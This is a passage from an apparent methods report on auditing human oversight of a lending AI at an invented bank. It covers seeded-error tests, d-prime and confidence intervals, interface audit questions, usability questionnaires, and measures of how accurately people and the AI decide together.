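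1. Choose old applications on which two senior lenders, working separately, reach the same decision. Repayment records alone won't do, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.
2. Plant errors in some of the files, preferably by giving the AI a wrong input, such as another person's debts. The score, recommendation and explanation will then fit together, as they do in a real mistake.
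3. Make sure that each file still contains evidence of the error, such as a bank statement with the correct debts. Otherwise the test measures luck.
4. Shuffle the files and have officers decide them on their usual screen in their usual time.
5. Record every decision and the officer's reason for it.

The choice of errors largely determines how hard the test is. Officers will catch a recorded age of 212 but may well miss a credit report that is four months out of date. The auditor should draw the errors from the bank's corrections and upheld complaints, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred, and report the catch rate for each type.

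### Two banks with the same override rate

Suppose two more invented banks, A and B, take this test. Each bank's officers see 200 cases, 40 of which have wrong recommendations.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that officers overrode | 22 of 40 (55%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Right recommendations that officers overrode | 16 of 160 (10%) | 30 of 160 (19%) |
| All overrides | 38 of 200 (19%) | 38 of 200 (19%) |
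| $d'$ | 1.41 | 0.05 |

As with North and South, the override rate doesn't distinguish these banks. The last row comes from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as this kind of task. For each file, the officer has some doubt about the recommendation and overrides it when the doubt passes a personal threshold. If officers can recognise errors, wrong recommendations will cause more doubt on average than right ones. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") is the distance between those two averages, in standard deviations.

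Let $H$ be the share of wrong recommendations that officers override and $F$ the share of right ones. If doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For Bank A this is $0.13 - (-1.28) = 1.41$. For Bank B it is $-0.84 - (-0.89) = 0.05$, so its officers could hardly tell wrong recommendations from right ones. They would have done about as well by overriding a fifth of the files at random.

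$d'$ is useful mainly because it separates the ability to recognise errors from the general willingness to override. If Bank B orders its officers to be more sceptical, they will catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and $d'$ will stay close to zero. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would wrongly conclude that the order had made officers better at recognising errors.

A high $d'$ isn't enough for a pass, however. Officers who overrode 8 of the 40 wrong recommendations and only one of the 160 right ones would have a $d'$ of about 1.66, better than Bank A's, while letting four-fifths of the errors through. They can recognise some errors but are too reluctant to act. The rubric should report $H$, $F$ and $d'$ together. (If officers override all or none of one type, the formula gives an infinite value. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to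 the number of cases in each group.)

The typed reasons show whether officers spotted the planted error, whether or not they overrode the decision. If Bank B's officers named the planted error in only three of their eight correct overrides, they made the other five for the wrong reason. If Bank A's officers noted the planted error in 30 files but overrode only 22, the bank should look at targets and authority before it pays for more training.

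### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the pass mark is 60%. Bank A's 55% looks like a narrow fail, but 40 wrong recommendations are too few to establish that. A standard 95% interval for a share $\hat{p}$ from $n$ cases, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.55$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so the officers' long-run catch rate could be well below or well above the pass mark. The 160 right recommendations don't narrow this interval, because they don't show how often officers catch wrong ones.

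With 40 seeded errors and this pass mark, the whole interval is above 60% only if officers catch at least 31, and below 60% only if they catch 17 or fewer. If they catch 18 to 30, the auditor can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 60%. If the true rate is 55%, the auditor would need around 380 seeded errors to show that it is under 60%. At one error in every five files, that means 1,900 files, or more than 300 hours of work at ten minutes per file.

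A test of 40 can still be worth running. Bank B's interval is about 10% to 35%, so B clearly fails. The intervals for $d'$ are roughly 0.9 to 1.9 for A and −0.5 to 0.5 for B, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor can therefore say with some confidence that A's officers are better at recognising errors than B's, but not whether A passes. The auditor should record A as "undecided" and run a larger test. The bank and the auditor should agree on that rule in advance.

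These intervals assume that the decisions are independent. If four officers made all 200, one careless officer could account for most of the misses, and the real uncertainty would be greater. Spreading the files across many officers and repeating the test every quarter with new files both help, though the officers may change between tests.

### The practical limits of seeding

Officers who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully. The test also has an error in every fifth file, while on an ordinary day the AI might be wrong in only one case out of 20. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring, and a morning of files with frequent errors doesn't reproduce those conditions. A good result therefore shows what officers can do under favourable conditions, but a bad result is more informative because officers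 would probably not do better when they are busy and expect no errors.

To get closer to normal conditions, the auditor can plant a few errors in the daily queue. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. The live test should use fictitious applicants, because a real applicant could lose a home if an officer accepted a planted refusal. The mailing system should block every letter about the fictitious applicants, and a second person should check each day that the block is working.

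Officers may recognise fictitious files if the supporting documents look too clean or the applicant never answers the telephone. The bank also has to label these files in its logs, where officers can't see the labels, so that the files don't distort the monthly figures or end up in the data that the software company uses to retrain the AI.

Secret testing can damage trust between officers and managers, especially if managers use a small sample to punish someone. An officer who misses three of five planted errors may have had a bad day. A reasonable compromise is to tell all officers that planted files will appear in the next three months, without giving dates, and to agree with their representatives on who sees the results. The auditor could report results by branch and give individual results only to the officer concerned. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives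 before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't mention tests like these, and employment law may require more.

Officers shouldn't be able to opt out of the scored sample, though, if that would leave only the confident ones. If individual consent is necessary, the auditor should report how many refused, because an 80% catch rate among the half who volunteered is weak evidence about the bank's officers as a whole.

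### What experiments have found

Experiments on over-reliance give some idea of what an oversight test might find. Bauer reports a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament from MRI scans. Each clinician worked both with and without the AI, which removes differences in skill between groups. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance.

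That figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show that the AI did harm. If a clinician made 50 errors alone and 11 with the AI, and five of the 11 came from following bad advice, the share would also be about 45%, even though the clinician made far fewer errors with the AI. To assess oversight, a rubric should use a more useful figure: how often clinicians followed the AI among all the cases where it was wrong.

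In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in decisions, but participants' own biases still had an effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

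Discrimination often leaves no evidence in a single file, which helps explain this result. Refusing a woman may look defensible until someone compares her file with that of a similar man who was approved. The bank's auditor could create 50 pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender, then lower the AI's score for the women and give each officer only one file from each pair. If officers approve the men more often, their oversight hasn't removed the bias, and the bank has a reason to strengthen systemic oversight. An analyst with the bank's full records can see a pattern that no officer can.

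Ordinary people can also be bad at recognising the AI's errors when the evidence is in front of them. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the average override rates of participants who saw only the AI's overall assessment give a $d'$ of about 0.3. Loan officers will probably do better with loans than the public does with cars, but an auditor shouldn't assume so.

Officers who pass the test once may not keep passing. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using an AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it, because they practise less and rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. The studies they cite include an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. The bank therefore has reason to repeat the test every year and to include some files without AI advice. If officers' unaided decisions get worse from year to year, the bank is losing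 the skill it relies on for oversight.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He says the evidence suggests people can't, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. An agency can answer any objection to its software by pointing to the official who has the last word, and both the agency and the vendor escape blame when something goes wrong.

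The argument applies to the bank. Suppose a consumer group complains that the AI is unreliable for recent immigrants, and the bank replies that an officer reviews every case. If the officers are like Bank B's, this reply is worthless, but it may be enough to keep the AI in use. When the press finds a wrongful refusal, the bank can then blame the officer who signed it. Gaube and colleagues share much of this worry, writing that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations.

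One reply is that oversight has had poor results so far because the conditions were poor. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight can work if the organisation provides the right information, training, authority and time, and they treat it as one safeguard within a larger risk management system. This is plausible, and Bank A's officers would be an example of partial success. But a defender of oversight can always blame the conditions, however much bad evidence there is. The reply therefore needs a test that could prove it wrong in a particular organisation.

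Requiring a person has value even if that person catches few errors, because it gives applicants someone to appeal to and makes someone at the bank answer for the decision. These benefits support a right to contest decisions more than they support counting officers as a safeguard against errors. The bank could provide a good appeals process without claiming that every first decision had received a meaningful review.

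Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirical evidence that any oversight they propose will work. He then wants the public to be able to review and approve the justification before a government agency adopts the system. A private bank has no equivalent of that democratic review, although its supervisor could demand the same evidence. A seeded-error test can supply part of that evidence, but it can't show whether the bank should use the AI at all.

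The rubric could easily become another source of false reassurance if a fail on oversight leads only to a recommendation for more training. Instead, if Bank B's officers can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, the bank should have to justify the AI as though nobody reviewed its output, until a new test gives a better result. If the AI's error rate is too high to defend without human review, the bank should stop using it for these decisions.

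## User experience: judging the interface without relying on satisfaction

When loan officers miss wrong recommendations, the cause may be the interface. It may not show how often the AI is wrong, or it may take five clicks to override a recommendation and only one to accept it. An audit of user experience should find such problems, but organisations often just ask users whether they like the system. A loan officer may like it because she can finish work early by accepting every recommendation with one click.

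### Whose experience counts

The officer works with the screen all day, but the applicant never sees it and deals with the bank through its letter, website, telephone line and appeal form. The 2023 proposal's user experience requirement concerns how a system presents information to the person deciding, so a rubric needs separate questions about the applicant.

Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a good question to ask: how would someone "know, understand, challenge and appeal" a decision? Andrews wrote the framework for the Australian public sector, but one of its cases involves a private company's tenant-screening software, CrimSAFE. A mother in Connecticut wanted her disabled son to move into her rented home. The automated tool led to a refusal and gave no reasons. The reason later turned out to be a dropped shoplifting charge from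 some years before the accident that disabled him. He spent a year longer than necessary in a nursing home. The people who screened tenants with the tool may have found it very convenient, and a survey of their satisfaction would have revealed none of this.

### From interface guidelines to audit questions

To assess the officer's screen, an auditor can start from the 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which were developed at Microsoft. The researchers collected 168 recommendations, grouped them into 35 concepts and discarded those too vague to design for, such as "build trust". They then made further cuts and had 49 design practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products.

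Those products included music recommenders and voice assistants, where mistakes do little harm. Guideline 2 is to help users understand how often the AI may make mistakes. One practitioner rated a music service as clearly applying it because the service used the phrase "we think you'll like". Officers at a bank could not learn the error rate from a screen that read "we think you should refuse".

Microsoft Research's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* says that the guidelines are not a simple checklist, that designers will have to weigh some against others, and that high-stakes uses may need their own versions. Guideline 13, for example, is to personalise the system by learning from each user's behaviour. At the bank, this could make an applicant's recommendation depend on which officer opened the file. The table turns four of the more suitable guidelines into audit questions and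 adds a fifth that the guidelines don't cover. The thresholds are invented.

| Guideline | Audit question | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Using only the screen, can officers find how often the AI is wrong for self-employed applicants? | 20 officers, and the error rate in the latest test | Fewer than 16 find the right figure |
| 8: Support efficient dismissal | Does rejecting a recommendation take more steps than accepting it? | Officers doing both on the live screen | It takes any extra step |
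| 9: Support efficient correction | Can officers correct a wrong debt figure and get a new score? | Ten officers, each with one such file | Any officer needs help or more than three minutes |
| 18: Notify users about changes | Do officers know what the last update changed? | A short quiz, one week after the update | Fewer than 80% name the main change |
| None | Do officers record their own decision before they see the AI's? | Times in the decision log | Any recommendation appears first |

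The invented bank fails the question on dismissal because it requires a typed reason only for overrides. Requiring a short reason for every decision would fix this and keep useful evidence for the auditor, though it would take time.

The error rate on the screen must also be correct. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants were given different accuracy figures for an AI whose real accuracy never changed. Participants followed the AI more when the stated figure was higher. A bank that still displays last year's figure after accuracy has fallen could therefore increase over-reliance.

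### Does the officer judge first?

None of the 18 guidelines calls for users to make their own judgement before they see the AI's. The closest is Guideline 3, on timing the AI's services to suit the user's task. The argument for judging first is that advice can act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it.

Kokje and colleagues tested several ways of delaying advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In two experiments, they could request either the AI's advice or its rating of how similar the faces were. Neither arrangement significantly changed overall accuracy compared with showing the same information from the start.

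The third experiment tested several arrangements with 86 people. In one, people decided first. If the AI's answer differed from theirs, they saw it and could change their decision. The table compares this arrangement with showing the AI's answer from the start, and gives results as shares of all decisions.

| | Advice from the start | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
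| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.9% |
| All wrong decisions | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Deciding first reduced over-reliance on the advice people saw. But in another 1.9% of cases, the person and the AI independently made the same mistake, and nothing prompted the person to reconsider. As a result, people who decided first did worse than the others when the AI was wrong. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement depends on the use.

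The bank should therefore get little credit just for having officers decide first. Recording the first decision is still worthwhile, because it makes some of the measures that Lee recommends possible. One is "changed-to-wrong", which counts the cases where someone abandons a correct judgement after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose officers are right on 150 of 200 test files before they see the advice and on 165 afterwards. The auditor can then find out whether they corrected 15 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 40 and made 25. In the second case, the bank has a serious problem with over-reliance despite the same overall gain. (Officers may click anything if the first decision doesn't count, so the auditor should also check how long they spend on it.)

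### What the common questionnaires measure

Organisations can choose from several established questionnaires about users' experience.

| Questionnaire | What people rate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (SUS) | Ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use" | Whether the decisions they find easy are right |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration | Whether a light workload comes from good design or skipped checks |
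| Trust questionnaires | Statements such as "I can trust the system" | Whether the AI deserves that much trust |

SUS alternates positive and negative statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If $x_i$ is the rating of statement $i$, the score is

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i - 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5 - x_i)\right]$$

An officer who gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2 produces a score of 75 out of 100. The score is not a percentage, and it is useful mainly for comparing two versions of a screen, or the same screen before and after a change.

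For NASA-TLX, people rate each of the six items from 0 to 100. In the original version they also compare the items in pairs to weight them, but many researchers just average the ratings. A lower score means a lighter workload, which isn't always good. South's officers, who missed most of the AI's errors, might well report a lower one than North's. A very high score is easier to interpret, particularly if it comes from the item on time pressure.

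Trust has no best score either, because the right amount depends on how reliable the AI is. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* therefore argues that designers and assessors should not just maximise trust. A bank that raised its officers' trust in an AI that was often wrong would make its lending worse. Answers also depend on the questionnaire, since some include negative statements such as "The system looks deceptive" and others only positive ones.

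### The Scorecard Table experiments

Users can also fill in a rubric, which asks about specific features of the system. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba et al., 2024) tested one called the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), which adapts US intelligence agencies' standards for analysts' reports. Its nine criteria are sourcing, uncertainty, distinguishing results from underlying data, analysis of alternatives, relevance to the user, logic, change from earlier results, accuracy and visualisation. Users scored each criterion from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), for a total between 9 and 36.

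Salehi and colleagues built two versions of a face-matching system, one designed to score high on the rubric and one to score low. Both asked for the user's own judgement before giving the AI's. The first also showed the AI's confidence, a check on whether the identity document had expired, and a page of details about the AI and its training data. The researchers randomly assigned 146 airport security officers to the two versions, and each officer judged 80 pairs of faces.

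In a second experiment, 23 intelligence analysts searched fictitious news stories for signs of a terrorist plot and wrote a 250-word report. The high version of their software included extra charts, the original documents and information about the AI. Two researchers graded each report from 1 to 5.

| | Officers, high version | Officers, low version | Analysts, high version | Analysts, low version |
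|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| Rubric total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Usability (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.65 | 3.49 | 3.90 |
| Average response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 274 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Performance | 0.77 accuracy | 0.75 accuracy | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The officers gave the high version significantly better scores on all nine criteria and trusted it significantly more on the questionnaire shown here, though not on a second one. They also took about 18% longer on each response, and their accuracy was not significantly different. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from slightly below zero to about 4.5 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful gain.

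Among the analysts, the rubric totals differed significantly, but the trust scores in the table, response times and report grades did not. Reports from the high version received lower grades on average, though 23 people are too few to conclude much. An auditor who saw only the rubric totals would have called the high version much better in both experiments.

The scores on the accuracy criterion are particularly worrying. Officers rated the high version of the face-matching system 2.82 for accuracy and the low version 2.42, even though both used the same algorithm. The high version gave them more information about accuracy, and they seem to have taken this to mean that the AI was more accurate. The algorithm had been right on about 95% of ordinary test images but only about 56% of a difficult set, from which the researchers took many of the 80 pairs. It isn't obvious that officers should have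 trusted it more, and Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether trust matched the system's performance.

The way participants filled in the rubric may also have widened the gap. Each question came with a description of the relevant feature, and the descriptions for the low version pointed out what was missing, such as any indication of the AI's confidence. Even so, officers gave that version an average of 2.32 for uncertainty. If the scale had included an anchor such as "1: the system gives no indication of uncertainty", they would have had little reason to score it above 1.

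### Why the link with trust proves less than it seems

Salehi and colleagues also found that people who gave a system a higher rubric total tended to trust it more. The totals accounted for 31% of the variation in trust among the officers and 58% among the analysts. But they filled in both the rubric and the trust questionnaire in one sitting, just after using the system. Someone who liked the system, or who tends to give high marks, would probably have scored it well on both. This can produce a strong correlation even if the rubric measures little beyond a general impression.

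Salehi and colleagues point out that the participants did not help design the systems or the rubric, so they had no reason to favour the high version. That addresses self-interest but not the shared general impression. The difference in trust between the two versions is better evidence because each officer was randomly assigned a version. It shows that the added features increased reported trust, but an audit needs to determine whether such features improve decisions.

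A better test would have auditors score several systems on the rubric, using documents and the live screens, while different people used the same systems on cases with known answers. If systems with higher scores also led to better decisions, the bank would have reason to take the scores seriously.

Later publications don't supply that test. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the rubric into a design method and links individual features of the analysts' software to trust, but it uses the same 23 analysts. It also reports that analysts with the high version took about ten minutes longer on average to complete the task. It lists applications of the rubric to air traffic control, satellite images and cyberattacks, but one of the rubric's creators is an author of each study. There still seems to be no independent evidence that a high score leads to better decisions.

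### A model from medical devices

Medical-device regulation offers a requirement that an auditor can check. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration describes how a manufacturer can show that people can use a device safely. The manufacturer first identifies the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if someone performs them wrongly or not at all. Representative users then carry out these tasks on the final design in realistic conditions. Observers record errors and near misses and ask the participants what went wrong. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. If a nurse likes an infusion pump but sets the wrong dose, the manufacturer must still investigate the error.

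The bank's critical tasks might include correcting a wrong debt figure, overriding a refusal and stopping a letter before it goes out. Testing these tasks is meant to find features of the screen that cause mistakes, while a seeded-error test measures how often officers catch mistakes. For example, an officer may choose "approve", go back to check a document, and not notice that the screen has returned to the AI's recommendation.

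Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to estimate exactly how common they are. If a problem affects a share $p$ of users, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants runs into it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 15 participants, the chance that at least one encounters a given problem is about 96% if it affects one user in five and 79% if it affects one in ten. The chance is only 14% if it affects one in a hundred, so the bank still needs logs and complaints to find rare problems.

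Watching people use an interface can reveal misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss. When Salehi and colleagues piloted their software for analysts, some participants thought the largest bubbles on a chart marked the most important topics, but size actually showed frequency. The researchers explained the chart in the training video but didn't test whether the analysts had understood it, a check that a medical-device test would include.

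Three audit questions for the officers could follow this model. The thresholds are again invented.

| What to test | Audit question | Evidence | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Can officers complete every critical task without help? | 15 officers, with an observer, on the live screen | The design causes any failure that the bank hasn't fixed and retested |
| Observed behaviour | Do officers open the supporting documents before they accept a refusal? | Screen logs for 100 accepted refusals | They did so in fewer than 90 |
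| Time available | Can officers fully check every file in the time they have? | Staff rosters and timed trials | The checks need more time than the roster allows |

Auditors should answer the question about time for the screen that officers actually use. Suppose each officer has three hours a day to handle 15 files, and a full check takes ten minutes. The checks take 150 minutes, which leaves half an hour. If a more informative screen slowed officers by 18%, as in the face-matching experiment, the checks would take 177 minutes. With one more file a day, officers would not have time to check every file fully, even if they preferred the new screen.

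### Following the applicants whom the bank wrongly refused

Banks may report what share of appeals succeed, but this figure is hard to interpret. A low share could mean that the first decisions were good or that reviewers approve whatever the officer decided. The figure also leaves out everyone who never appealed. A small number of appeals isn't reassuring either. Andrews reports that under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly charged people with 470,000 debts, which it agreed to refund or cancel as part of a class-action settlement.

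A more useful figure is the share of wrongly refused applicants who get the decision corrected. To estimate it, senior lenders can recheck a random sample of refusals from six months ago. The auditor then interviews the applicants whom the bank should have approved and looks up what happened to any appeals. Here is an invented result for 100 such applicants, following Andrews' four verbs:

| Stage | Applicants who reached it |
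|---|---|
| Know that an AI was involved and that they can ask for a review | 90 |
| Understand the result well enough to identify the mistake | 50 |
| Challenge the decision | 20 |
| Win the appeal | 16 |

The bank could truthfully report that 80% of these appeals succeeded, even though only 16% of the people it had wrongly refused got a loan that way. Forty people in the table knew they could ask for a review but couldn't identify the mistake, so the bank should start by rewriting its letter. Thirty more found the mistake but didn't appeal, perhaps because the form was too long or they had already borrowed elsewhere. The bank must also offer to put things right for the other 84 as soon as the auditor finds them.

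Finding 100 wrongly refused applicants could require checking thousands of files, and a small bank may have to settle for 20 or 30. That is too few for a precise percentage but probably enough to reveal a stage where most people give up. If the bank can't find or contact these applicants, the auditor can ask people from outside banking to complete an appeal using an invented refusal letter. These participants won't be as worried or as short of money as real applicants, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

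Interviews and satisfaction surveys help explain such results. Applicants can say why they gave up, and officers which screen they dread using. A poor usability score is also a reason to look for problems, even if officers pass every task, because people who find a system tiring may start to take shortcuts. But a good score shouldn't make up for a failed task. If four out of 15 officers send the wrong letter, the bank has to fix the screen even if officers love it.

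## Real-world performance: measuring the decisions people and AI make together

A bank can make worse lending decisions after buying an AI, even if its loan officers pass every task on a well-designed screen. To check for this, an auditor has to compare three sets of decisions on the same loan files: those the officers make alone, those the AI makes alone, and those the officers make after seeing the AI's advice.

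The accuracy figure in the software company's test report covers only the AI's decisions, and the files used in the test may be unrepresentative. To grade the AI on repayment, the company needs loans that have run their course, so its test set contains only people whom a lender approved. The AI could be right about 84% of these people and do much worse on the kind of applicant lenders used to refuse. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's outputs, such as its test scores, from its outcomes, which are its effects on people and institutions once it is in use.

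### What the bank has to log

Lee proposes measures of joint performance that an auditor can calculate from a system's logs. For each case $j$, the auditor needs four entries: the right answer $y_j$, the person's decision $h_{0j}$ before seeing any advice, the AI's recommendation $a_j$, and the person's final decision $h_{1j}$. The auditor can use timestamps to confirm the order of the last three.

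The first decision is the entry banks are most likely to lack. Without it, the auditor can't separate over-reliance from mistakes that officers would have made anyway.

Officers who know that advice is coming may not try very hard on their first decision. One remedy is to withhold the advice on a random tenth of files, so that any first decision might be the final one. The software should still calculate and store its recommendation for those files. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this deploying the tool silently.

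The right answer is the hardest entry to obtain. As in the seeded-error test, senior lenders can supply it. This time they form a panel and decide the files again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the officer's decision. The results then measure agreement with expert judgement rather than whether borrowers repay.

### The measures on 1,000 files

Suppose an expert panel makes a new decision on each of 1,000 of the bank's loan files. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the files are a different set from those in the earlier tests.

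| Who was right before the advice | Files | Officer right after the advice | Officer wrong after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the officer and the AI | 680 | 680 | 0 |
| Only the officer | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 160 | 130 | 30 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |

In Lee's formulas, $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. $O_j$ equals 1 if either the officer's first decision or the AI's recommendation was right.

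| Measure | Formula | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[h_{0j}=y_j]$ | 78% |
| AI accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[a_j=y_j]$ | 84% |
| Team accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[h_{1j}=y_j]$ | 85% |
| Team gain over the human | Team accuracy − human accuracy | +7 points |
| Team gain over the AI | Team accuracy − AI accuracy | +1 point |
| Best achievable accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j O_j$ | 94% |
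| Avoidable error | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (O_j-\mathbf{1}[h_{1j}=y_j])$ | 9% |
| Changed-to-right | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[h_{0j}\neq y_j]\,\mathbf{1}[h_{1j}=y_j]$ | 13% |
| Changed-to-wrong | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbf{1}[h_{0j}=y_j]\,\mathbf{1}[h_{1j}\neq y_j]$ | 6% |

Lee calls best achievable accuracy "oracle best accuracy" and avoidable error "regret_best". An officer would reach 94% only by always knowing whether to trust the AI or the first decision, so Lee treats the figure as a reference point, not a target. It separates the 150 wrong decisions into 90 that were avoidable in this sense and 60 that were not. The bank could try to prevent the 90 by changing how officers use the advice, but preventing the other 60 would require a better AI, better-informed officers or more information in the file.

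### What verdict the numbers support

The AI helps the officers. The 95% confidence interval for their seven-point gain runs from about 4 to 10 points. Whether the officers help the AI is much less certain. They corrected it on 40 files and rejected its right answer on 30, a net gain of ten files. If $b$ is the number of files on which only the team was right and $c$ the number on which only the AI was, the interval for the difference is

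$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With $b=40$ and $c=30$, it runs from −0.6 to +2.6 percentage points. The panel would have to re-decide about 2,700 files, with the same proportions, before the interval excluded zero. (If a few officers made most of the decisions, it would need more.)

The verdict also depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose the 40 corrections all prevented wrongful refusals, the 30 mistakes were all loans to people who couldn't repay, and the bank counts a bad loan as twice as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The officers then prevented 40 units of harm and caused 60, so the bank would have done better by following the AI. Applicants might weigh the errors differently. The rubric should set the weights before anyone sees the results, and the audit report should also give the unweighted figures.

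The bank still has legal reasons to keep its officers, and applicants still need someone to appeal to. But the bank can't use these figures to claim that human review makes the AI's decisions more accurate. It would be equally wrong to advertise the seven-point gain without mentioning that the AI alone did about as well as the team.

The most promising files are the 260 on which the officer and the AI disagreed. Officers ended up right on 170 of them, or 65%. If the bank sent each disagreement to a second officer, who decided without knowing which answer was the AI's, it would make more correct decisions as long as second officers were right on more than 65% of these files. The auditor could test this on old files before the bank changed anything.

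### How often the combination beats both

The bank's result is slightly better than older experiments would suggest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations. Except in the first row, the comparison is with the people or the AI, whichever did better alone.

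| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

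Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the last two rows. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain both results.

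AI has improved a great deal since June 2023, so it is probably now better than the people in many more workplaces. This is true at the bank, where the AI scores 84% and the people 78%. But results varied so much between experiments that the bank can't use an average in place of its own measurement. In most of the experiments, a person made the whole decision after seeing the AI's. Only three divided the task in advance, which is too few to show whether a better division of labour would help.

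More recent work on diagnosis is more encouraging about combining people and AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for 2,100 cases found that groups containing both were more accurate than either alone. People and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. The study used written cases rather than patients in a clinic, but the result supports trying a second officer on the bank's disagreements.

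### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

An expert panel avoids the problem of refused applicants by using judgement in place of repayment. A bank that wants evidence from repayment itself faces what researchers call the *selective labels problem*: the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, offer a partial solution. The organisation randomly shows or hides the AI's advice, lets people decide as usual, and compares the two groups. Here is an invented result for the bank after the loans have ended:

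| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 575 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 45 |
| Refused | 400 | 380 |
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would repay if approved. The officers who saw the advice made 35 more good loans, so they must have wrongly refused about 35 fewer people. They also made 15 fewer bad loans. In general,

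$$\text{change in errors} = \text{change in defaults} - \text{change in repaid loans}$$

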